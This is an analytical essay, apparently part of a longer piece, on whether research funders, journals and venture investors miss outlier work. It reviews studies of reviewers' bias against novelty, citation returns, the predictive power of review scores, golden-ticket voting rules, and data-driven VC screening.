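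Most of the prize winners in the 95% never had a realistic chance to compete, so the figure doesn't mean that all of them would have scored badly. In 1985 the Olympiads had about 345 participants from 38 countries, and many of today's prize winners were already adults. Fewer than 10% of participants in the mathematical Olympiad have been women. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population, but in Agarwal and Gaule's data they supplied 48% of the mathematical Olympiad's competitors and 64% of its gold medallists. Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent a team.

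Even among competitors with the same marks, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from rich countries to earn a mathematics PhD. They also published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule can't rule out that they had trained harder for the contest or preferred careers outside mathematics, but poor-quality universities and lack of money are also plausible causes. Later work cited by Agarwal and colleagues found that medallists were more productive if they moved to the United States, and that many couldn't afford to study where they wanted.

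This is a problem for anyone who hopes to fix an imitation model by training on later results instead. An outcome model fitted to these careers would score an applicant from a poor country below one from a rich country with the same marks. The lower score would correctly forecast what usually happens. But a funded place may remove the obstacle that held earlier applicants back, so a university offering one needs to predict how each applicant would do with it.

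## Do grant reviewers mark down novel proposals, and does novel work pay off?

Research funders choose projects as well as people, and a scientist with a conventional CV can propose something nobody has tried. Results are easier to trace in grantmaking than in admissions, because published papers cite the work they build on and databases track who later cites them. Researchers have used these records to measure how unusual a project is, how reviewers treated it and what it produced.

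### How to measure novelty

Most measures of novelty treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had a trained librarian give each grant proposal about 12 keywords from the standard list for indexing medical papers, which makes about 66 possible pairs. A proposal's novelty was the share of its pairs that no earlier paper in the PubMed database had combined.

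Other measures use the journals that a paper cites. Uzzi and colleagues, in *Atypical combinations and scientific impact* (2013), compared how often papers cite two journals together with how often this would happen if citations fell at random:

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation of the random results.

A low z means an unusual pair. A paper's novelty depends on its most unusual pairs and its conventionality depends on its typical pair, so one paper can score highly on both. Among the 17.9 million papers studied, those most likely to become highly cited were very conventional overall but included a few unusual pairs.

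In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) measured a paper's novelty by counting the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper had cited together since 1980. They gave more weight to pairs of journals with little in common. One 2001 paper, which showed how the epilepsy drug valproic acid works, cited 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of those pairs were new, including one between a journal on gene expression and one on psychiatry, and that put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty. About 89% of papers from that year had no new pairs.

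A project that scores highly on these measures is an outlier in the strict sense, whatever its quality. But the measures miss some kinds of novelty. A new instrument or a surprising observation may not produce an unusual reference list. The keyword measure misses ideas too new to have a keyword, and the journal measures miss new combinations of ideas from the same journal. Wang and colleagues also counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. This removes trivial combinations but also some dead ends, which could make novelty look more rewarding than it is. They checked their main results against other choices.

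### Do reviewers mark novelty down?

Boudreau and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real competition for seed money at a US medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. The researchers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 faculty members, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it.

The expected score was 2.7 points (about one standard deviation) lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel. Scores rose with novelty among the least novel proposals, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

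The experiment randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, so it gives good causal evidence that reviewers who worked closer to a proposal's topic scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Novelty can't be randomly assigned, so to isolate its effect, Boudreau and colleagues had to control for the author's citations, the proposal's length and topic, and other factors. They had this information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, and the most novel fifth would be only about ten.

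The study also can't show whether the reviewers were wrong, because it did not measure how good the projects really were. Boudreau and colleagues concede that highly novel proposals may have worse results on average. A funder might still want some of them for the spread in their results, but the scores gave no sign that reviewers had noticed any such spread.

In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined which of its standard R01 grants the NIH renewed, using data on 103,164 funding periods between 1980 and 2015. About 45% were renewed. They measured risk in four ways, all based on the papers the grant had already produced.

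| Measure of risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the least risky tenth |
|---|---|
| Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Later papers cite the work but not its sources ("disruption") | 11.1 points lower |
| Keyword pairs new to the scientist | 6.9 points lower |
| Keyword pairs that no comparable NIH grant used | 4.0 points lower |

More novel projects, however, were renewed more often, by about as much as riskier ones were renewed less often. The two studies used different measures of novelty, which may be why this seems to contradict the experiment. Boudreau and colleagues counted keyword pairs that nobody had published before. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared in the previous three years, which would include work on a fashionable new topic. The renewal reviewers could also see what the first grant had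 produced, while the medical school's reviewers had only a proposal.

Risky work could have lower renewal rates even if reviewers weren't biased against it. Part of the value of funding risky projects is that the NIH can drop the ones that fail when they come up for renewal. A scientist whose interests have changed may also let a grant lapse and apply for a new one. The data don't show who applied for renewal, so this would look like a penalty.

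Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that some penalty may be justified, but give two reasons to think this one is too large. First, on most of their measures, the penalty was larger for novel topics and for new investigators, where reviewers know least and have the most to learn. Second, among renewed grants, papers from risky grants were cited more often in patents than papers from safer ones, as we would expect if reviewers held risky work to a higher standard. The second reason is weaker than it looks because it compares averages. Risky renewed grants could be better on average even if the ones that were barely renewed were no better than the safe ones that were barely renewed. On one of the four measures, the difference also reversed after they controlled for the first grant's output.

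The study includes no rejected first applications. In a memo for Brookings (2023), Azoulay proposed that the NIH use its own records to check whether first applications also face the penalty. Some experimental evidence suggests they do. In *Peer review* (2022), reviewers scored proposals after reading mock comments, and the risks in those comments predicted their scores more strongly than the strengths did.

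### Why journals may treat novelty better than funders do

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, looked for the same penalty in about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals, and didn't find it. The journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts, by the z-score measure, 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

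The preference for novelty came mainly from editors. Reviewers' recommendations had little relationship with novelty, but at *Cell*, when papers had equally enthusiastic reviews, editors were 18 percentage points more likely to accept one from the most novel fifth than from the least novel fifth. Conventionality helped more than novelty did. Across all the journals, the acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional fifth, so a paper made up entirely of strange combinations would probably have had trouble getting accepted.

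Missing papers could account for some of this. Teplitskiy and colleagues needed the published version of each manuscript to calculate its novelty, and at *Cell* they couldn't trace 46% of the rejected manuscripts, compared with 5% of the accepted ones. Suppose a journal accepts 20 of 100 novel manuscripts and 20 of 100 ordinary ones. If 60% of the rejected novel manuscripts can't be traced, but only 40% of the rejected ordinary ones, the apparent acceptance rates are 38% and 29%, and the journal seems to favor novelty by nine points when it has no preference. Nobody knows whether novel manuscripts go missing more often.

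There is also a good reason for the two results to differ, which Gross and Bergstrom set out in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021). Reviewers value research that changes what they believe. Journal reviewers can see the result, while grant reviewers have to guess it.

For example, suppose an experiment will settle whether a hypothesis is true, and a reviewer thinks it is true with probability p. A positive result would raise her probability by 1 − p and a negative result would lower it by p, so the expected size of the change is 2p(1 − p).

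| | Expected change in belief, as a proposal | Change in belief, as a paper with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long shot (p = 0.05) | 0.095 | 0.95 |

The same unbiased reviewer would prefer the even chance to the long shot when judging proposals, but would prefer the long shot when judging finished papers. A funder that asks reviewers which proposal will teach them most should therefore expect them to reject long shots, even if they have nothing against new ideas.

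### What novel papers return

Wang and colleagues followed about 660,000 papers published in 2001 for 15 years. They compared "highly novel" papers (the top 1% in each field) to papers with no new journal pairs, controlling for field and the number of references and authors.

Highly novel papers had a wider spread of citations. Their odds of being in the most cited tenth, rather than the middle 80%, were 18% higher, and their odds of being in the least cited tenth were 15% higher. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher.

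These effects are real but small in absolute terms. If an ordinary paper has a 10% chance each of ending up in the top tenth and the bottom tenth, a highly novel one has chances of about 11.4% and 11.1%. Its chance of reaching the top 1% is about 1.6%. A funder that swapped 100 ordinary papers for 100 highly novel ones could expect less than one extra paper in the top 1%, and more than 98 of the novel papers would not reach it.

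Citation counts may understate the benefits of novel work. Among papers with the same number of citations, highly novel ones had 26% higher odds of being cited by a later hit, so novel work also seems to help other people produce important papers. But the study includes only published papers, which leaves out novel projects that failed so badly that nobody wrote them up, so the true share of failures is probably higher.

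### Why a short citation window undervalues novelty

Novel papers take longer to get noticed. Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1% by citations over periods of less than three years. From the fourth year they were more likely to be in that group, and the gap kept growing. Moderately novel papers, which had at least one new journal pair but were not in the top 1% for novelty, took longer still. They were behind ordinary papers over periods of less than five years and clearly ahead only over nine years or more.

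Much of the delay depends on which fields the citations come from. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1% for citations from other fields, but no clear advantage in their own field, where they started behind and took more than seven years to catch up. Citations from other fields arrive late for every kind of paper. In each of its first seven years, a typical paper gets fewer citations from other fields than from its own, and after that it gets more.

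An outcome model could therefore rate novel work lower if trained on two-year citation counts but higher if trained on 15-year counts. In 2026, though, the newest papers with 15 years of citations date from 2011, so a model trained on them would have no data on fields that have appeared since. Short citation windows are also a problem for NIH renewals, because an R01 grant lasts at most five years. When reviewers decide whether to renew it, most of its papers are still at the age when novel work looks worst.

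Judging papers by journal prestige doesn't help either, because highly novel papers appeared in journals with an impact factor (the average number of recent citations per paper) about 17% lower than comparable papers did. This seems to conflict with the preference for novelty that Teplitskiy and colleagues found, but the two studies measured novelty differently, and only one included papers that a journal had rejected.

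### How much do review scores predict?

Two large studies of NIH grants seem to disagree about whether reviewers can identify good research. Li and Agha (2015, annotated for students in Science in the Classroom as *Does peer review choose the best science?*) studied about 130,000 funded applications. Grants that scored one standard deviation worse received about 15% fewer citations, even after controls for the applicant's record and institution.

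Lauer and colleagues (2015) studied 6,873 grants that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded over 30 years. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Haining Wang, 2026) reports that review scores in that study barely distinguished the grants that produced a paper in the top tenth for citations from those that didn't, with an area under the curve of 0.52. If you pick one grant from each group at random, the one that produced a top-tenth paper has the better score 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

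Both findings can be right, because a weak relationship can be easy to detect in a large sample but almost useless for judging a single grant. If the correlation between scores and later results were 0.05, the area under the curve would be about 0.53. Yet across 130,000 grants, that correlation would be 18 standard errors from zero. Li and Agha probably found a somewhat stronger relationship than this, but they also looked at different outcomes, years and institutes. In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy argues that even the link between top scores and hit papers is weaker than we would expect if reviewers were accurate.

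Range restriction explains part of this weakness, since both studies cover only funded grants, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If scores had a correlation of 0.5 with results among all applicants, and the agency funded the top 17%, the area under the curve among funded grants would still be about 0.63. The observed figure is 0.52, so scores probably predict citations poorly among all applicants too, unless reviewers are much better at spotting hopeless proposals than at ranking good ones.

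### What does a cut-off discard?

In 2009 the US economic stimulus gave the NIH extra money, and its heart, lung and blood institute used some of it to fund 165 R01 grants whose scores had missed the usual cut-off. Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared them with 458 grants that had met it. The 165 grants were smaller and shorter, but Haining Wang reports that their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of the other grants.

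This is some of the best evidence available on work that a funder would normally reject, but it can't show that the two groups were equally good. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about 0.18 standard deviations would not be statistically significant. If scores have a correlation of 0.1 with results, and the two groups' scores were a full standard deviation apart, the expected difference in results is only 0.1 standard deviations, which is below that threshold. Counting results per dollar may also make small grants look better, if the first $100,000 spent on a project achieves more than the last. These were also near misses that the institute had chosen to fund, so we can learn little from them about proposals far below the line.

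Clancy describes another study of the stimulus that provides contrary evidence. Park, Lee and Kim (2015) found that the projects NIH reviewers picked had, on average, a higher scientific impact than those funded only because of the extra money. The safest conclusion is that reviewers have some ability to identify higher-impact projects, but that a proposal just below the cut-off is not much worse than one just above it.

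Journals provide more evidence on rejected work because a rejected paper can usually be published elsewhere. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* describes how Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The three journals published 62, and other journals published 757 of the rest. The 62 had more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

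Missing all 14 papers doesn't show that the journals systematically turn away the very best work. If they had picked 62 of the 819 papers at random, there would still be about a one in three chance of missing all 14. The result is therefore consistent with journals having no ability to spot the very best papers. It also doesn't show that the 14 were unusual, since an editor may reject an excellent paper simply because it is outside the journal's subject.

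Rejected papers also usually do worse than these examples suggest. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that at 93% of the journals it studied, papers previously rejected elsewhere got fewer citations than the median paper in the same journal.

### What happens when a funder tolerates failure?

A funder can also change what scientists propose. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding US biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds people for long, renewable terms, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The NIH mostly funds specific projects and expects results before it renews a grant.

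The study compared scientists appointed by the institute with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, giving more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the appointees. Appointment was associated with about 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. The appointees also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

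Since the appointees wrote 39% more papers overall, their share of flops stayed about the same. Their share of top papers rose by around 40%. If these estimates are right, the scheme produced more hits without making the typical paper riskier, a better outcome than "high risk, high reward" suggests.

The comparison can't show that tolerance of failure was the cause. An appointment also brings more money, prestige and freedom from writing grant applications, and any of these could help someone produce a major paper. The institute also chooses its scientists carefully, and its selectors may have noticed from conversations or unpublished results who was about to do something important. Weighting can't correct for information that isn't in a publication record. As Azoulay and Greenblatt point out, the study also doesn't show that NIH reviewers punish risk, because scientists may propose safer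 projects when they have to show results sooner. To separate these explanations, a funder could choose its scientists first, give them all the same annual budget, and then decide at random who gets the longer term.

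## Does disagreement among reviewers point to hidden winners?

Funders usually average their reviewers' scores, and among funded grants those averages predict results only weakly. Averaging may be part of the problem, because it discards disagreement among reviewers. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal scores of 7, 7 and 7 out of 10, and another 10, 6 and 4. The first wins on the average, 7 to 6.7. It also wins if the funder wants to avoid strong objections, since its lowest score is higher. The second wins if the funder requires only one enthusiastic reviewer.

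### Is the 10 knowledge or luck?

Suppose each score is the proposal's true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the highest of three scores will be 0.85 standard deviations above the true quality. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, a proposal whose true quality is 7 will get a top score of about 8.7 on average. Under these assumptions, a funder that knows a proposal's average score learns nothing more about its quality from seeing that one reviewer gave it a 10.

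Real panels' decisions depend a lot on luck. Wang cites a 2011 reanalysis of Australian grant scores, which found that 59% of the 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed funding with a different draw of reviewers.

But this luck also weakens the case for the unanimous proposal. With errors of 2 points and nothing else to go on, it has only a 58% chance of being the better one. If the reviewer who gave the 10 knows something the others don't, perhaps because she has used the proposed technique, the proposal she favored could easily be better.

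Averaging could take account of what a single reviewer knows if the scale were long enough. Suppose a project's value is the sum of three parts, and each reviewer can judge only one. The first project's parts are worth 7, 7 and 7, and the second's are worth 100, 6 and 4. The second project is worth about five times as much, but on a form that stops at 10 it scores 10, 6 and 4, and its average falls below the first's.

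### Why investors let one partner decide

In *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (2020), Malenko, Nanda and colleagues asked 55 of the largest US venture capital firms how their partners vote on deals, and 35 replied. For seed deals, the earliest investments in a startup, 60% of the firms let a single "champion" go ahead whatever the other partners thought. Another 30% allowed this unless someone vetoed the deal. Only 20% used the champion rule at the next stage, and even fewer did at the growth stage. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so they were changing their own rules as companies matured. In *Catching outliers*, the version that *The Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, they report that investors said they used the rule to "catch outliers", meaning startups with exceptional returns.

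Returns vary more at the seed stage than at later stages. In data on 8,603 investment rounds, at least three quarters of seed rounds returned nothing, while the top 1% returned 125 times the investment or more. In the latest-stage rounds, the top 1% returned 20 times or more.

Malenko and colleagues built a model to explain the change in voting rule. A project's value is the sum of M independent characteristics, such as its technology, team and market. Each of N partners sees one characteristic perfectly and votes yes or no. The firm invests if at least k partners vote yes, and k = 1 is the champion rule.

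The best rule depends on how the characteristics are distributed. If they are normally distributed, a superb project is usually good at many things, so several partners will like it. If they are heavy-tailed, a superb project usually has one extreme strength and is mediocre otherwise, so one partner sees the strength and votes yes while the others may well vote no. In the heavy-tailed case, the champion rule is the best of these voting rules if enough of the total value comes from the very top projects.

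Even a champion rule can miss most of the very best projects in the model. As a project's value grows without limit, the chance that the rule accepts it approaches N/M. With five partners and 20 characteristics, that limit is one in four, because the project's astonishing strength is usually in a characteristic that no partner can see.

In a numerical example with those figures, a fund that makes 25 investments has a 55.7% chance of at least one tenfold return under the champion rule, 20.2% under majority voting and 15% if all five partners must agree. Malenko and colleagues note that the example exaggerates the gap because it assumes the partners' information is independent.

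This argument supports the champion rule over other ways of counting yes-or-no votes, but not over averaging honest, detailed scores. If the partners shared exactly what they had seen, they could add up the values and wouldn't need to vote. The rule also depends on trust, because partners who care too much about their own finds will champion weak pet projects, and majority voting can then do better. The survey shows what investors do but doesn't measure whether it makes them more money.

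### Do divisive startups do better?

Gius (2024), in *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, tested disagreement as a signal of success using data from 67 competitions in which judges scored 2,650 startups from 1 to 7. Disagreement between judges scoring the same startup accounted for 62% of the variation in scores.

Among startups with the same average score, those that judges disagreed about more did better. A 20% increase in disagreement was associated with about a third more funding. Based on the published estimates, an increase of one standard deviation in disagreement was associated with a 5 percentage point higher chance of reaching $1 million in annual revenue. The average score was still the better predictor, with a 9 point higher chance for an increase of one standard deviation.

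The pattern depended on how distinctive the startup was, measured by how little its description resembled any other in the data. In the less distinctive half, disagreement predicted funding but not revenue, a successful sale or listing, or the company's prominence. Gius suggests that investors with champion rules may be backing any startup that divides opinion, including familiar ideas that reviewers disagree about only because of error, and warns against using such a rule for every deal.

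Divisive startups did not close more often than others, which suggests that their reviewers' disagreement did not simply reflect risk. Gius also tested the explanation in the Malenko model by adding a measure of how uneven each startup's scores were across criteria such as team and product. This barely changed the results, and startups with uneven scores did not reliably do better. The champion rule may therefore help investors for a different reason from the one in the model.

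The study is correlational, and its outcome data are patchy. Gius matched only 40% of the startups to one business database and 28% to another. For companies still operating, the chance of a sale or listing is the database's own forecast. The study also provides little evidence about exceptional success, since 62% of the startups with revenue data had reached the $1 million mark.

Some of the disagreement came from unclear applications. Disagreement fell by about a fifth between rounds, after startups had revised their materials in response to feedback, even when all the judges in the later round were new. A funder with a divided panel could therefore start by asking the applicant to clarify.

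### What program directors did with divided reviews

The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a US government agency, funds high-risk energy technology. Outside experts score the proposals, but a program director on a three-year term recommends which ones to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those reviewers disagreed about. Proposals with a high top score were more likely to be funded, while a low bottom score made no clear difference. Among proposals with at least three reviews, the result for top scores held, but the result for overall disagreement became too uncertain to rely on.

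Of the 165 completed projects, 55% would not have been funded if the agency had simply ranked proposals by average score. These projects did about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest.

This is encouraging but weak evidence for discretion. With so few projects, a simple comparison would miss a gap of less than about 15 percentage points in the share that published a paper. The data also end by early 2016, too soon for most breakthroughs to show. Equal results could mean that directors spotted merit that reviewers missed, or that the scores carried so little information that ignoring them did no harm. The high-scoring proposals that directors turned down could help show which explanation is right, but they have no results to compare.

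### Uneven projects and divided panels

Gius treated uneven scores across criteria and disagreement between judges as separate things, and evaluators seem to treat them differently too.

In *Are Transformational Ideas Harder to Fund?*, Krieger and Nanda (2021) studied a pharmaceutical company's contest for breakthrough ideas. Employees watched the finalists' pitches, scored each project on five criteria, and then divided 100 imaginary dollars among the four projects in their session. When two projects had the same average score across the criteria, employees gave less money to the one with uneven scores. The typical uneven project scored high on transformational potential and breadth but low on feasibility and speed. The company had told employees to give transformational potential the most weight.

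The study has no data on how the projects turned out, so this caution may have been justified. But it means a brilliant but flawed project can lose before anyone averages the panel's scores, because each reviewer has marked it down for being uneven.

Scientists were more favourable to projects that divided reviewers. In *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), 313 biomedical researchers with NIH grants ranked projects in sets of four, based on invented scores from a review panel. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for a variance 1 unit higher. At that rate, a project with scores of 10, 6 and 4 would beat one with three 7s, because its variance of 6.2 is worth about 0.6 points and its average is only 0.3 points lower.

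This preference for disagreement was mild. A rise of one standard deviation in the average score raised a project's chance of selection by 18 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the same rise in variance. The researchers did not favour projects that split reviewers into two opposing camps. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists tended to drop a project with divided scores when they had to cut one, but did not tend to add such a project when they had more money.

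Carson and colleagues estimate that adopting these preferences would reverse about 10% of funding decisions near the cut-off if funders followed only the scientists closest to the topic, and 5% if they followed all the scientists. The experiment measured only what scientists prefer, so it can't show whether those reversals would produce better research.

### A test on 10,625 rejected papers

A golden ticket is a rule that lets one reviewer advance a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. Such a rule could affect many proposals. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* cites one set of Swiss funding records in which 22% of the unfunded proposals had at least one vote above the funding line.

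Wang needed results for rejected work to find out whether lone supporters are right. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, publishes the reviews of papers it rejects, and many of those papers later appear elsewhere and are cited. Wang took 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020, and used different rules to choose which would have been accepted if the conference had a few more places.

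The lone-supporter rule ranked papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, adjusted for the average score and the number of reviewers. The table shows the average citation percentile after two years for the papers each rule chose, compared with a lottery among all rejected papers. The budget is the number of extra places as a share of the papers accepted that year.

| Rule | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
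|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +10.7 | +7.0 | +6.6 |
| Highest single score | +9.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 |
| Most disagreement (variance) | +0.7 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Lone supporter | +3.8 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

At the 10% budget, ranking by average score beat the lone-supporter rule by 7.75 percentile points, with a 95% interval of 4.35 to 11.09. The lone-supporter rule did about as well as a lottery, with any difference probably smaller than 5 points either way. At the 5% budget, the estimate was too imprecise to show whether the two were equivalent. Wang chose the 5-point margin after seeing preliminary results.

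The 7.75-point gap is weaker evidence against golden tickets than it seems, because the adjustment made the lone-supporter rule about as likely to pick a paper with a terrible average as one that had nearly got in. The rule therefore ignored the average, and the gap mainly shows that the average is useful. The comparison with the lottery is a better test of whether lone support adds anything, and there was no sign that it did.

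A second check had the same result. Wang paired rejected papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had at least one score good enough for acceptance and the other had none. Across 698 pairs, the difference in citations was 0.17 percentile points, with an interval of −2.6 to 2.8.

A reviewer with a real ticket might use it on the paper she scored highest. The closest rule in the table is choosing papers by their highest single score, which did almost as well as choosing by average score. But its advantage disappeared after adjusting for the average, so it worked because papers with one very high score tend to have high averages too.

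Wang cites two earlier studies that conflict on whether disagreement among reviewers is linked to citations. One from 2018 found no link among 227 funded grants, but the sample would include few proposals with a single supporter, since these would rarely have been funded. The other, from 2024, found that ICLR papers with inconsistent scores received more citations, even among rejected papers. In Wang's own test, choosing the papers with the most disagreement did better than the lone-supporter rule at the 10% budget but not clearly better than a lottery.

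### What the test leaves open

The case for golden tickets rests on rare, exceptional successes, but Wang reports only average percentiles. Suppose tickets raised the share of chosen papers that reach the top 1% from 1% to 3%, and the additional top papers would otherwise have been average. The mean percentile would rise by only about one point, too little for this study to detect. Percentiles also hide differences at the very top, because a paper that transforms its field scores barely higher than one that just reaches the top 1%.

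Counting top papers directly would be difficult too. At the 10% budget, the lone-supporter rule chose 686 papers, of which 455 had citation records. If 1% of those reached the top 1%, there would be only about five to count. Most funders would also hand out few tickets, so the 1% budget may be the most realistic. At that budget, the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish the lone-supporter rule from either the lottery or the average.

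The reviewers were also only giving scores, not choosing whom to champion, and a generous reviewer could score every paper highly. A reviewer with only one ticket would have to decide which proposal deserved it most, and might draw on knowledge that never appears in a score.

Wang could find no citation record for 30% of the rejected papers. The overall pattern held under three plausible assumptions about their citations. For the lone-supporter rule to beat the lottery by 5 points, its papers without records would have to rank about 18 percentile points higher than the average rejected paper. That seems unlikely, but the data can't rule it out.

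### Golden tickets in use

The Villum Foundation, a private Danish funder, has offered golden tickets since 2017 in a programme called the Villum Experiment. It calls them decisive votes and says they are meant to "respect the uniqueness of outliers". According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, the 2025 panel had 21 members, and three of them rated each application without knowing who wrote it. Each member could cast one decisive vote. The foundation tries to fund every application that gets one, though it can disqualify applicants after checking their CVs.

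Panel members never discuss the applications (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025, *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review*), so a member who supports one doesn't have to persuade the others.

No published study shows whether projects chosen this way do better than the ones they displace. Researchers have interviewed and surveyed grant holders about risk-taking, including 24 described in an Aarhus University summary of one study. The foundation could learn more by following projects that received decisive votes and those that narrowly missed funding in the same round. Even then, the grant itself might explain part of any difference between the two groups.

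In the United States, golden tickets are still a proposal. In April 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, asked Congress to fund a unit to study how science works. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that golden tickets are among the ideas the unit would pursue. In late August, the House committee approved a spending bill for the NSF, but AIP reported that the Senate had not yet released its own. The NSF announced its Office of Metascience in September, but Wang found no plan to evaluate the results of the proposed trials.

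Reviewers may also not use their golden tickets. An earlier NSF scheme let staff fund promising ideas without the usual peer review. The Good Science Project reports that staff could have spent up to 5% of the agency's budget this way but spent only about 0.6%, even though an evaluation judged the scheme highly successful. A trial of golden tickets would need to record how many reviewers use them as well as what the chosen projects achieve.

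## Which startups and research targets get backed when choices follow past data?

Startup investing is a good test of whether choosing by past data misses outliers, because a few deals bring in most of the money. In the returns that Malenko and colleagues analysed, the top 1% of seed rounds paid back at least 125 times the investment. If all rounds had been the same size, that 1% alone would have returned at least 1.25 times the total invested.

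Suppose a new screening tool lowers an investor's chance of backing one of these companies from 1% to 0.8%. That costs 25 cents for every dollar invested. To make up the loss, the investor would need about eight deals in every 100 that would have failed to return three times the investment instead. So a tool can raise an investor's success rate and still lower their overall return.

Rejected startups also leave better records than most rejected candidates, because a company that one investor turns down can raise money from another, and its results are then visible. Some venture capital firms adopted machine learning while others did not, so economists can compare the two groups.

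### More survivors, fewer big wins

In recent years, dozens of venture capital firms have built platforms that track startups automatically and score them using data on earlier ones. In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) studied how this changed which startups the firms backed.

To measure how unusual a startup's business was, he compared the text of its business description with those of startups in the same industry that venture capital firms had already funded, as he explains in HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*. A startup with low similarity counts as an outlier.

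Firms that adopted the technology got better at picking startups that survived and raised more money, but only among businesses that resembled earlier ones. They also shifted their investments toward such businesses and became less likely to back companies that went public or produced highly cited patents.

Shrinkage could explain this, since a model has few past cases of any new kind of business. The improvement among familiar businesses may be less impressive than it sounds, because raising more money depends on another investor's decision. A platform could do well on that measure by learning what other investors like.

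The losses are harder to dismiss because going public is much closer to exceptional success than most outcomes in studies of hiring or admissions. Mazet Sonilhac, in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, also worries that founders might respond by starting more familiar businesses, leaving investors with fewer unusual ones to choose from.

### Did the technology cause the change?

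A firm that had already decided to make safer investments might hire data scientists to help. Its portfolio would then become more conventional after it adopted the technology, but the earlier decision would be the cause.

To deal with this, Bonelli used the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud-computing service. Renting computers from Amazon made software and web businesses much cheaper to start, so investors in those industries suddenly had more startups to look at and a stronger reason than other investors to automate their screening. If the launch affected their choices only through automation, any later difference in what they backed must come from automation.

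That condition may not hold. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, found that as startups became cheaper to launch, this led investors to "spray and pray", giving small sums and little oversight to more companies and abandoning them more readily. This could lower the share of deals that end in a stock-market listing even if investors used no algorithm. Cheap cloud computing may also have produced many similar web companies, which would make portfolios look more familiar.

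However, an investor who puts small amounts into many startups should have more failures, and Bonelli found that adopters had fewer failures among familiar businesses. The direct effects of cheap computing therefore can't easily explain the whole pattern. They are a more plausible alternative explanation for the fall in big wins, which matters most for outliers.

### Investing outside the usual network

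Venture capital firms traditionally find most of their deals through people they know. Crumling (2024), in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, asked whether data helps them find deals outside those networks. One platform she describes tracks more than 80 million companies and 600 million people.

Crumling studied 927 US venture capital firms between 2010 and 2022, and counted a firm as data-driven from the date it hired its first data scientist or similar employee. After that hire, firms made 15% more investments a year, or about half an extra investment, outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states that receive 73% of the money US venture capital firms invest. In areas with fewer than 25 venture deals in the previous five years, the increase was 60%, but that is only 0.15 of an investment a year, from roughly one deal every four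 years to one every two and a half.

A later summary of her research for ECGI, a network of corporate-governance researchers, puts the total increase at about 20% a year, including investments outside a firm's main industry. Data-driven firms were particularly likely to back first-time founders and founders who had not attended elite universities.

A growing firm might hire a data scientist and widen its search at the same time, so Crumling compared data-driven firms with firms that took on a new general partner in the same year. The data-driven firms' total investments grew no faster, but more of their deals were outside their usual network, so growth is an unlikely explanation. A firm might still have decided to look beyond Silicon Valley first and then hired a data scientist to help. To address this, Crumling used variation in firms' early exposure to AI and in when they raised new funds,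 and the result held.

Data-driven firms' investments outside the three states were more likely to fail than those inside, but also more likely to go public or reach a valuation of $1 billion. A wide spread of outcomes like this gives an uncertain candidate option value.

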